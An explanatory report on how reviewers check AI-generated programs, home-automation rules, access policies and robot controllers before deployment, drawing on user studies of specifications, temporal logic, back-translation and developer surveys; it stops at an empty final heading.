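# How reviewers check what AI-generated code and policies will do before deployment

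## What is being checked, and why reading the text does not settle it

Pre-deployment review means finding out what software will do before anyone lets it act for real. Engineers have always done some of this, but AI has made it a larger part of their work. A language model can write a program, a set of home-automation rules or a security policy in minutes from a sentence or two of ordinary English, and a person must then decide whether to let the result run. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the usual safeguards cannot keep up, partly because models produce code faster than people can examine it. Generated code also looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests whether or not it does what its user meant.

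In the rest of this report, the artefact is the thing under review, fixed in the form in which it would run. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether it may run. A specification states what the artefact should and should not do, and can be written as plain language, examples, tests or logic.

### Four kinds of artefact

Programs are the most familiar kind, and their reviewers are mostly professional developers. On GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, a change arrives as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the shared version. Deployment means merging the change and then releasing the merged version to users. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells developers to check the work of Copilot, the company's AI coding agent, thoroughly before they merge it. If a team requires approvals, approval from the developer whom Copilot asked for a review does not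 count, so another reviewer must also approve. Any team that requires approvals can now let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This setting is off by default, and any new change to the code cancels the AI's approval.

A trigger-action rule has the form "if this happens, while these conditions hold, then do that". Services such as IFTTT, Zapier and Home Assistant popularised the form (*Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, 2026), and language models now translate everyday requests into it. The reviewer is often whoever looks after the devices in a household, who may never have written code. In the Google Home app, an administrator of the home types or speaks a request, such as locking all the doors when everyone is away, and a model returns an automation with what Google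 calls starters, conditions and actions. The administrator can edit each part before saving it. The automation is deployed when it is activated, and it may then affect everyone who lives in the home.

Google also offers a script editor with a "Validate" button, which confirms that a script can run but not that it does what the user intended. Google's *Create home automation scripts with AI* leaves that second check to the user and warns that generated scripts can have unexpected results. A valid script goes live as soon as the user saves it, unless the user switches activation off.

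An access policy is a set of rules about who may do what to which resource. Security, compliance and operations teams review such policies, and the "who" is now often an AI agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced a service that converts rules written in English into Cedar, a formal policy language (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway then checks each request from an agent to a tool against the policies. An example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* allows a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. Cedar refuses anything that no policy permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". Deploying a policy here means switching the policy engine from log-only mode, in which it records what it would have decided and blocks nothing, to enforce mode, in which its decisions take effect.

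"Policy" can also mean a learned controller, which training produces and which maps what a machine senses to what it does next. Many robot arms work this way. The controller is a very large collection of numbers, with no rules anyone can read, so engineers judge it by watching it act. Deploying it means giving it control of a physical machine, so the first real trial of a bad controller is already a small-scale deployment. Trials on real robots give the most direct evidence because they include the sensor noise, contact forces and control delays that *X2Real* (2026) lists. They are also slow and expensive, as *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes, and *RoboWorld* (2026) adds safety and human oversight as further constraints.

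### Two questions that are easy to run together

A reviewer who asks whether an artefact "works" may be asking whether it meets its specification, or whether the specification matches what the person wanted. Engineers have long called the first check verification and the second validation. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter on systems engineering, describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". A system can pass verification and fail validation, which NASA warns leads to delay and extensive rework.

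Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model-written program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted every repeated number removed entirely would expect 1, 3, 4. Checking the program against the request would not expose the mistake, because the program satisfies one reading of the request.

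Lahiri proposes turning the request into conditions that a machine can check. For the user who wanted 1, 3, 4, the conditions are that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the original list appears in the result. Both are necessary. If the user omits the second, a program that always returns an empty list passes. *Intent Formalization* acknowledges that although people can test code against a specification, only the user can confirm that the specification itself is right.

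Gaps of this kind are normal. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) assumes that a formal specification may capture less than the user meant, in which case many different programs will satisfy it. The refund policy limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so an agent could pay out $499 forty times in an afternoon without violating it. A reviewer who compares the Cedar text with the English sentence will find an accurate translation, because the sentence doesn't limit the number either. The reviewer would have to check separately whether the sentence allows more refunds than the shop can accept.

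### One front door, three programs

A reviewer can misjudge what the artefact does even when the specification is clear. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes an example built around a smart lock. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the example illustrates a property of rules and does not test any AI system.

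Alice wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep and also whenever it is night. She uses Program A, but sometimes finds the door unlocked at night, so she edits the rules into Program B. Her visiting mother distrusts Program B and proposes Program C. In shortened wording, the rules are these:

| Rule | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Alice falls asleep, lock the door | If Alice falls asleep, lock the door | If Alice falls asleep while it is day, lock the door |
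| 2 | If night falls, lock the door | If night falls, lock the door | If night falls, lock the door |
| 3 | If the door unlocks while Alice is asleep and it is night, lock it | If the door unlocks while Alice is asleep, lock it | If the door unlocks while Alice is asleep, lock it |
| 4 | (none) | If the door unlocks while it is night, lock it | If the door unlocks while Alice is awake and it is night, lock it |

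Several of these rules respond to an unlocking by locking the door again. Zhao and colleagues assume that a rule that reverses its own trigger prevents the triggering event, so under this reading the door never unlocks. They chose it to avoid confusion about whether an action occurs. A real lock might instead open briefly before locking again, which would matter for security.

Under that assumption, reviewers can compare the programs by working out, for each combination of Alice's state and the time of day, what happens when somebody tries to unlock the door.

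| Context | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice awake, day | Unlocks | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| Alice awake, night | Unlocks | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Alice asleep, day | Unlocks | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Alice asleep, night | Stays locked | Stays locked | Stays locked |

Rule 3 is the only rule in Program A that stops the door from unlocking, and it applies only when Alice is asleep at night. Program A therefore lets the door unlock in the other three contexts, while Program B lets it unlock only when Alice is awake during the day. The programs differ when she is awake at night, which is the fault she noticed, and when she naps during the day, which is a fault that was hard for her to notice.

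Programs B and C behave identically. Rules 3 and 4 of Program B overlap when Alice is asleep at night. Program C removes this overlap and still covers every context that Program B covers. Rule 1 of Program C does nothing when Alice falls asleep at night, but the door is already locked by then, because rule 2 locked it at nightfall and rules 3 and 4 have kept it locked.

A reviewer cannot tell how similarly two programs behave from how similar their text is. A text diff, which developers use daily, shows the lines that differ between two versions. It would mark one altered rule and one new rule between Programs A and B, and two altered rules between Programs B and C. The edits look about equally large, but Alice's change the outcome in two of the four contexts and her mother's change it in none. A behaviour diff would show this immediately, because it displays the situations in which two versions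 act differently. Zhao and colleagues built such displays and tested them with 107 people.

Whether Programs B and C match depends on the state the house starts in. Suppose Alice switches the rules on at eleven at night, while she is awake and the door is unlocked. Under Program B the door locks when she falls asleep, but under Program C it stays unlocked, because rule 1 applies only by day and nobody has triggered the other rules. Zhao and colleagues compare programs only in states the house can reach from its starting state. If the door is locked at the start, it is never unlocked at night under either program.

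Program B meets Alice's stated wish in every context, but it also stops her from unlocking her own front door after dark to let in a guest or take out the rubbish. That is literally what she asked for, and only she can say whether she meant it.

### Different readers, different rules

Working through the table assumes that everyone agrees on what each rule means. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, found that people do not. They wrote short rules and showed them to 60 online workers in the United States, about half of whom had never programmed. One group of rules turned the lights on, and the workers were asked when the lights would go off again. When the trigger was a momentary event, such as the doorbell ringing, an average of 56% of answers were that the lights would stay on. When the trigger was a condition that lasts for a while,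 such as rain, the average was 33%, even though the instruction to the lights was the same. Many people evidently expected an action to undo itself once the condition behind it had passed.

In a follow-up study, Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people about a rule that sets the thermostat to 75 degrees Fahrenheit if it is snowing. Twenty-seven thought the heating would stay on after the snow stopped, and 15 thought it would switch itself off. On any given system, one of those groups is wrong, however carefully its members read the rule. The same confusion appeared when participants wrote rules themselves. Asked for a thermostat that stays off unless the weather is cold, 33 of the 42 wrote the rule that turns the heating on, and only 6 also wrote the rule that turns it off. Almost none of the participants had used a service for writing such rules before, so regular users may do better. But a householder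 who asks an AI system for a first automation is in much the same position as the participants.

### How much each kind of check covers

If reading is not enough, the reviewer has to look at behaviour, and methods for this differ in how many situations they cover. The state space is the set of all combinations of conditions the artefact could be in. Alice's door has eight states, because she is awake or asleep, it is day or night, and the door is locked or unlocked. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number.

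A preview shows what an artefact would do in chosen situations before it acts for real, and it covers only those situations. Testing also covers chosen situations, but it adds a verdict on each one. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is right. For Alice, a test might try the lock at night while she is awake, and the oracle would be her statement that the door should stay locked. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a human has to make this judgement. Language models can now write the judgements as well as the test inputs, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cautions that a generated judgement can be wrong.

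Simulation means running the artefact against a model of the world instead of the world itself, and it covers a sample of the situations that the model can produce. Even a large sample can give a misleading result. For robot controllers, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misjudge a controller that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

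Formal analysis mathematically checks every case in a model of the artefact. The table of four contexts is a small example, done by hand. On a larger scale, AWS uses automated reasoning to flag generated access policies that allow too much or too little, or that contain conditions that can never be met. The guarantee applies only to what the model includes. A proof that Alice's front door stays locked all night covers every combination of sleep and daylight, but not a flat battery in the lock, which the model leaves out.

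## Stating what the program or policy should do

Reviewers start by writing down what the program or policy should do, preferably before anyone looks at what the AI generated. A reviewer who reads a generated program first can easily mistake what it does for what they originally wanted. Reviewers can also compare behaviour with the written requirement in every later check.

Requirements come in several forms. For Alice's front door, they might look like this:

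| Form | Requirement for Alice's door |
|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "Keep the front door locked at night and when I'm asleep." |
| "Always" and "never" properties | The door should always be locked while it is night. The door should always be locked while Alice is asleep. |
| Worked example | It is 11 p.m. and Alice is awake. Somebody tries to unlock the door. It stays locked. |
| Logical formula | G((night ∨ asleep) → locked) |

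The formula means that the door is locked whenever it is night or Alice is asleep. All four versions would keep out a late guest, as Program B did. This is easiest to see in the worked example, because it describes an evening Alice can picture.

### What a model adds to a plain sentence

Most people instruct AI systems in plain sentences, and the model has to fill in whatever those sentences leave out. Andrao, Morra and Schiavo, in *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, studied this with 14 people with intellectual disabilities. Home automation could make such people more independent, but they often cannot use the existing tools. The participants watched eight videos of a smart home at work and gave the instruction that would produce each scene. They gave 127 instructions, 112 of them in writing. The researchers classed 56 of these as rules. They gave each rule to ChatGPT-4o with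 a list of devices and a basic floor plan, and asked for pseudo-code, an outline of a program for people to read.

Two researchers then judged whether each outline would work in a real home, and found errors in 19 of the 56, or 34%. Six outlines had direct safety implications. Five responded to fire or smoke by opening all the doors and windows, which can spread both. In one of these, the participant had asked only for a warning if the house was on fire, but the code sent the warning and then unlocked the doors and opened the windows. In the sixth, a participant had written about waiting until the bathroom was free, and the code locked the bathroom door until a sensor detected movement inside, which could trap someone.

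In one case the danger came from the participant, who wanted the smoke to escape so that a dog would be safe, and the video for that scene showed a door opening. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the participants' disabilities affected the error rate. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and the prompt required code without comments, which left no room for a question or a warning. Even so, few people who ask for a fire alarm would think to add that the windows should stay shut.

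Professional policy writing has the same problem. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate English statements into Rego, a language for access policies. They found that some of the policies compiled cleanly but were less restrictive than the original statements. Qualifiers such as "for their team" disappeared, and a permission for "the assigned nurse" became a permission for every nurse. Some statements that forbade an action became policies with no active rule against it. When the model worked from a single prompt, this happened to 62.5% of the prohibitions.

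Their remedy is to turn each sentence into a six-field form before anyone generates code. The fields are the decision (allow or deny), the subject, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose. If the subject, action or resource is missing, the process stops and shows the administrator what is missing. Otherwise, a model writes the policy from the form, and other software checks and tests it. On 372 statements, this produced a passing policy 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

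A policy passed if it compiled, satisfied a style checker and gave the expected results on tests that should succeed and tests that should fail. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing does not mean the policy fully agrees with what its owner meant. The form still helps reviewers, because if a sentence contains "when assigned" and the condition field is empty, the omission is easier to see in the form than in a page of Rego.

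### "Always" and "never"

A property is a statement that should always hold, whichever rules make it true. Suppose someone wants the window closed when it rains. The trigger-action rule "if it begins to rain, close the window" does nothing if somebody opens the window after the rain has started. The property "the window should always be closed while it is raining" covers that case too.

Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, asked 71 owners of smart devices for statements that should always or never be true in their homes. Nearly all the answers fitted one of seven templates. Half of the participants saw four sample statements first, and this changed what they wrote:

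| Template | Example from a participant, shortened | Share without samples | Share with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state always or never holds | The refrigerator is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| An event never happens | The thermostat never goes above 75 degrees | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| A state lasts for a set time | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| States always or never occur together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run at once | 0.3% | 0.2% |
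| A state always or never holds during another | The stove is always off if no one is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| An event only or never happens during a state | The window never opens while the air conditioning is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event always or never follows another within a set time | The door locks after I come in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Without samples, about 65% of the statements were unconditional, meaning they fitted one of the first two rows. With samples, the share fell to about 29%. People seem to have more conditions in mind than they write down unprompted, so it may be worth showing householders a few conditional requirements before asking for theirs.

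Zhang and colleagues built a tool called AutoTap around these templates. The user fills in a template from menus, and AutoTap uses mathematical search, without a language model, to find trigger-action rules that guarantee the property. To test whether properties are easier to get right than rules, Zhang and colleagues recruited 78 people online and randomly assigned each to write one or the other. After a short tutorial, each person attempted seven everyday tasks drawn at random from a set of 14. Two researchers marked the answers.

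In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on the curtain cord whenever the curtains are open. The user can prevent this with a single property stating that the vacuum should never be on while the curtains are open. With rules, the user needs one for when the vacuum starts and another for when the curtains open. Under 5% of the people writing rules produced both, while over 55% of the people writing properties solved the task. A common mistake among the other property writers was to choose the template "should always occur together", which would start the vacuum every time the curtains opened.

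The group using properties gave a higher share of correct answers on all 14 tasks. The difference was statistically significant on five, most of which needed several rules to cover every case. When one rule was enough, such as to stop a room from getting too hot, the two groups did about equally well. On a task that needed either two properties or six rules, everyone in both groups missed something. Zhang cautions that the tasks came partly from the earlier survey of "always" and "never" statements, so they probably favour properties. On a standard usability scale, the rule interface averaged 70.4 and the property interface 63.2, a difference just short of statistical significance.

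One template originally read "event E should always happen while state S is true", which could mean either that E happens only during S or that S triggers E. The team later replaced "always" with "only".

Properties also don't specify how a system should satisfy them. For example, a program could keep a window closed in the rain by never opening it. AutoTap avoids this by changing only behaviour that breaks the property, but a reviewer cannot assume that other generators do the same. The vacuum property can be satisfied by stopping the vacuum or by closing the curtains, and the householder may prefer one. Given 158 sets of correct properties from the study, AutoTap found rules for 157. It usually produced one candidate program, but for one set it produced 27 because each of three rules could open any of three windows.

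### Worked examples

An example pairs a situation with the right outcome. For Lahiri's request about duplicates, one line stating that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4 would have made clear that the user wanted every copy of a repeated number removed. It would still leave other questions open, such as whether the output must keep the original order, because 1, 3, 4 is also in ascending order.

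People can also take examples from past events. Another of Zhang's tools, TapDebug, lets users look through the history of their household devices and mark events that should not have happened, or moments when something should have happened but did not. The tool then proposes rule changes that fit those marks. Programmers usually write their examples as tests, which a computer can run.

### Whether people can read formulas

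Formulas are precise enough that software called a solver can check them automatically. Many researchers also claim that people can read them. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of notations for describing how things change over time. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

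The basic version is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- G(x): x holds now and at every later step.
- F(x): x holds at least once, now or later.
- X(x): x holds at the next step.
- x U y: y holds sooner or later, and x holds at every step until then.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how people misunderstand these operators. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk by a roboticist whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. When translating English sentences into formulas, the students got 47% of answers wrong in both of the rounds that the paper reports in detail, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating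 formulas into English, the students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". For example, if an alarm must stay on permanently once there is smoke, the correct formula is G(smoke → G(alarm)), where G means "always". Without the inner G, the formula becomes G(smoke → alarm), which allows the alarm to stop as soon as the smoke clears. The online workers in Huang and Cakmak's study disagreed about a similar question, whether the lights would stay on after the rain stopped.

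People also misunderstood the "until" operator, U. The formula "locked U awake" is false if Alice never wakes up, because U requires the second condition to become true eventually. In everyday English, "the door stays locked until Alice wakes" can be true even if she never does. When translating formulas into English, half the students in one round and nine of the 11 in another treated U as if the second condition might never become true. Some people also assumed that the first condition has to stop when the second begins, which U does not require.

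The students did better when they had to say whether a single sequence of events satisfied a given formula. In one round, about one answer in eight showed a misconception. This figure is not directly comparable with the translation errors, because a yes-or-no answer can be right by luck.

### Judging everything a formula allows

A reviewer has a harder job than translating a formula or checking one sequence. They have to decide whether everything the formula permits is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested this with signal temporal logic, or STL, which adds measurements and time windows to LTL. As a simple case from the research literature, they quote a formula equivalent to this one, where z, y and v are measurements and the braces hold the start and end of each time window:

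(G{470–491}(z < 1.69) ∧ G{473–490}(v ≥ 3.31)) ∨ (¬G{470–491}(z < 1.69) ∧ F{473–491}(y < 10.54))

There are two ways to satisfy it. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, and v stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z is at least 1.69 at some point between 470 and 491, and y is below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491.

The 62 participants, some of them specialists in formal methods, saw a blue team playing capture the flag on a small grid. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who stood still. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a different starting position and specification, and had to say whether every plan the specification allowed would win. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" and "invalid because blue could lose". Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas,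 some as indented English and some as decision trees.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between participants. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They judged most valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong when blue could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

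Participants preferred the formulas in English, but the translation did not significantly improve their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this with active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Their participants judged whether a robot would always reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. One group only answered. A second group had to draw three permitted routes that won before answering "valid", or one permitted route that lost before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, and software told them whether each route satisfied the specification.

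Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant, even though the people who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

It would be a mistake to read the two averages as an improvement from 45% to 65%:

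| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Participants beat random guessing by 12 points in the earlier study and 15 points in the later one, but the games were different and the later specifications were longer. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had stopped trying, which probably raised their average. They counted an answer as wrong if the person gave up on drawing a route, which lowered it a little. They found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid, so the bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear. Neither study tested a language model, and both used toy games, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a safety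 engineer would do with a familiar machine.

The routes suggest why people fail. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it, but did not find the permitted route that lost. One participant described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a good way to read any specification, because the reviewer then looks for bad behaviour that it allows instead of confirming that it allows good behaviour. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such edge cases and show them to the reviewer.

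### Translating the rules back into English

If the reviewer cannot read the formal version reliably, software can translate it back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. This is called back-translation. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, use it on access policies:

1. A language model reads each sentence of a requirements document and fills in a fixed template: who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition.
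2. A conventional program, with no language model in it, turns the completed templates into a formal policy and records which sentence each rule came from.
3. Each rule that grants, denies or requires an action becomes an English sentence again, through fixed wording.
4. A separate call to a language model compares that sentence with the original, using the two preceding sentences to work out words such as "he".
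5. If they do not match, a person reads both, along with the model's one-line reason, and corrects the rule if necessary.

The comparison can reveal errors in a policy that is well formed. For example, a sentence may let a user see a patient's medical identifier, while the rule grants access to the patient's whole record. The researchers tested 120 rules that an earlier project had deliberately broadened in this way. Structural checks found 9.2% of them, and the comparison found 90.8%.

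The researchers also tried the method on real output from 714 sentences about a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. They marked the results themselves, with some help from a language model, and judged that 31 sentences had come out wrong. The method sent only 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%) to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 errors. Of the other 49, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct.

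Some of those 26 catches did not come from back-translation. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model had turned a permission or duty into a statement that one thing contains another, which left no rule to translate back and compare. Habib and colleagues catch most of these errors with simple checks that need no language model, such as flagging a sentence that contains "may" or "must" but has produced no permission or duty. Without such checks, a requirement lost in the first step can go unnoticed.

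Using a second model for the comparison has a weakness too, because both models may misread a sentence in the same way. Habib and colleagues found 26 errors when they used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, both to extract the rules and to compare them. When gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, did the comparison instead, the method found 24. The two models together found 27, so the second caught only one of the five errors that the first had missed. Three of those five were rules that had lost a condition but stayed close to the wording of the sentence. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also saw conditions disappear, and a lost condition usually gives somebody more access than they should have. A reviewer with little time could therefore search the original text for words such as "after", "only" and "when", and check those sentences personally, whether or not the software has flagged them.

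It also matters which version of the policy is translated back into English. Habib and colleagues translate from the completed templates, which record conditions. The software they used to enforce the policy cannot check conditions, and their standard export granted conditional permissions at all times. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions gave more access than the policy stated. A reviewer who read the English for one of those permissions would see the condition and reasonably assume that it was enforced. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export, which withholds conditional permissions and leaves the application to check them.

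Even a perfect back-translation only shows that the rules match the sentence, so it would not expose the gap in the shop's refund policy.

In many organisations the written access policy is out of date, so *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) starts from records of who has used which resources. Its system, LANTERN, works out formal rules that would account for the recorded access. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then summarises the rules for managers, with instructions to avoid technical terms and explain the business logic. The managers compare the summary with what they meant to allow.

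Here a model writes the final English summary without fixed wording, so this last step can introduce a mistake. If the summary leaves out an exception, a manager who reads only the summary won't know the rule has one. Before approving the summary, the manager should ask someone who can read the formal rules to check each sentence against the rules it summarizes.

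## Reading the code, alone and with an AI reviewer

Once the requirement is in writing, the reviewer can read the code and judge whether it meets the requirement. Reading can expose almost any kind of mistake, including ones nobody thought to test for, but it is slow and depends on the reader's attention. Many teams now have an AI model read the code as well.

### How a careful reading goes

A careful reader compares the code with the requirement, follows a few inputs through it, looks for anything that should be there but isn't, and checks what else the change affects. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a short Python function that shows why a reader should do all of these. The function sends a request to a website, together with "headers" that describe the request. In outline:

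1. If there are default headers, copy them into a new collection. If there are none, set the collection to None, Python's value for "nothing".
2. Add the headers that the caller supplied.
3. If the data is a dictionary (a set of named values), convert it to text and add a header that gives its format.
4. Send the request and wait for the answer.

In the experiment, some readers saw step 3 labeled as written by an AI tool that had been prompted to convert the data and set the headers. Step 3 does both. But if there are no default headers, step 1 sets the collection to None, and the program crashes when a later step tries to add a header to it. Someone who read only step 3 would miss this, because the cause is in step 1. Step 4 sets no limit on how long to wait, so the program may hang if the website never answers.

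Readers of AI-written code have particular reason to look for missing security checks. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them do security-related tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks in the interview, and the assistant tended to leave out protections that nobody had requested. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers, who used to think about security while writing code, now leave much of it until review, when they are often short of time. As with the shop's refund policy, reviewers won't find a missing protection by comparing the code with the request if the request didn't mention it.

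### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. The survey ran in August and September 2026. The developers reported these ways of reviewing the code that agents write:

| Method | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the change | 53% |
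| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

Reading is evidently still the main method, but developers find it hard. Large changes across several files were difficult for 55% of them, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said that reviewing agent-written code was generally not a challenge, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up as agents produce more code.

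These answers show what developers believe they do and what they find difficult, but not how many mistakes they catch. Someone who says they compare the output with the requirements may spend an hour on it or half a minute. People also forget, and they may want to seem careful, even though the survey was anonymous. Unflattering answers are probably more trustworthy, and half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

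The sample has limits too. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers, most of them in the United States, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. They also tried to detect whether people had used AI to fill in the survey, but could not rule it out.

Developers also say they are stricter with AI-written code than with other people's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about both. Of these, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. They also put less faith in tests for AI-written changes, where 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence,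 compared with 28.5% for human-written changes.

### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent also runs commands, reads files and installs software while it works, and it often asks the developer for permission first. These actions can cause harm that doesn't appear in the finished code. For example, a command may delete data, or a file the agent reads may contain passwords.

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve seven kinds of action without close review. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approve at least one kind this way. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. Only 20% keep or audit a log of what their agents have done.

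Among developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. However, people who inspect diffs reported more care with four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers have something concrete to check in a diff, whereas for a permission request they have to predict the effects of something that has not happened yet.

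Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Quick approval is sometimes reasonable, because many actions are familiar and harmless. The survey also did not cover which actions developers had already approved in their settings. Still, the findings suggest that a manager should not assume that a developer who reads code carefully has also watched what the agent did.

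### How many mistakes readers find

To measure how well reviewers detect mistakes, researchers need to give them work with known mistakes. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) did this with marketing and sales professionals, who increasingly use AI to analyse data but cannot read the programs it writes. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote and ran programs to answer eight business questions about a television company's sales, then explained its methods and results in plain English. The researchers hid the code and corrected the explanations where necessary so that they described it faithfully, but kept the model's own flaws in the analysis.

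Ten people took part in the first round. Each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who did best earned a bonus. Even so, the participants did not reliably find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Most overlooked that the model had ignored seasonal effects when explaining peaks in sales, although people in marketing know about these effects.

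In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and split the explanations into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version of the pricing task found the flaw. When each step also listed two alternative methods, four of nine found it. The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. These figures are rough, because in groups this small one person changes the result by about 11 percentage points.

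Professional developers can read the code, but complexity makes them worse at judging it. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, even though practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they treat AI-written code more strictly.

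Khojah and colleagues recorded where 32 software practitioners looked while reviewing four Python files, averaging 77 lines, for up to ten minutes each. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools were common. The researchers planted faults in it and labelled certain passages as AI-generated for some participants but not for others. Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which the researchers took to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The study did not count how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The labels included a prompt, which fourteen participants used as a requirement or as background for their review, so it is worth keeping prompts with the code.

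In one of these two experiments, people looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, and in the other, the label made no clear difference. Neither result supports the simplest form of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice without enough checking. In that form, people would be less careful whenever they knew that a machine wrote the code.

The bias may still affect what people pay attention to. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers trusted AI-written code about equally whether it was routine or critical to security. The assistant presented both the same way, with no sign that one was riskier. In an earlier experiment with 47 people, which Bappy and colleagues cite, Perry and colleagues found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Before reading a change, a reviewer can guard against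 this by deciding which parts could do the most damage, then starting with those.

### Adding an AI reviewer

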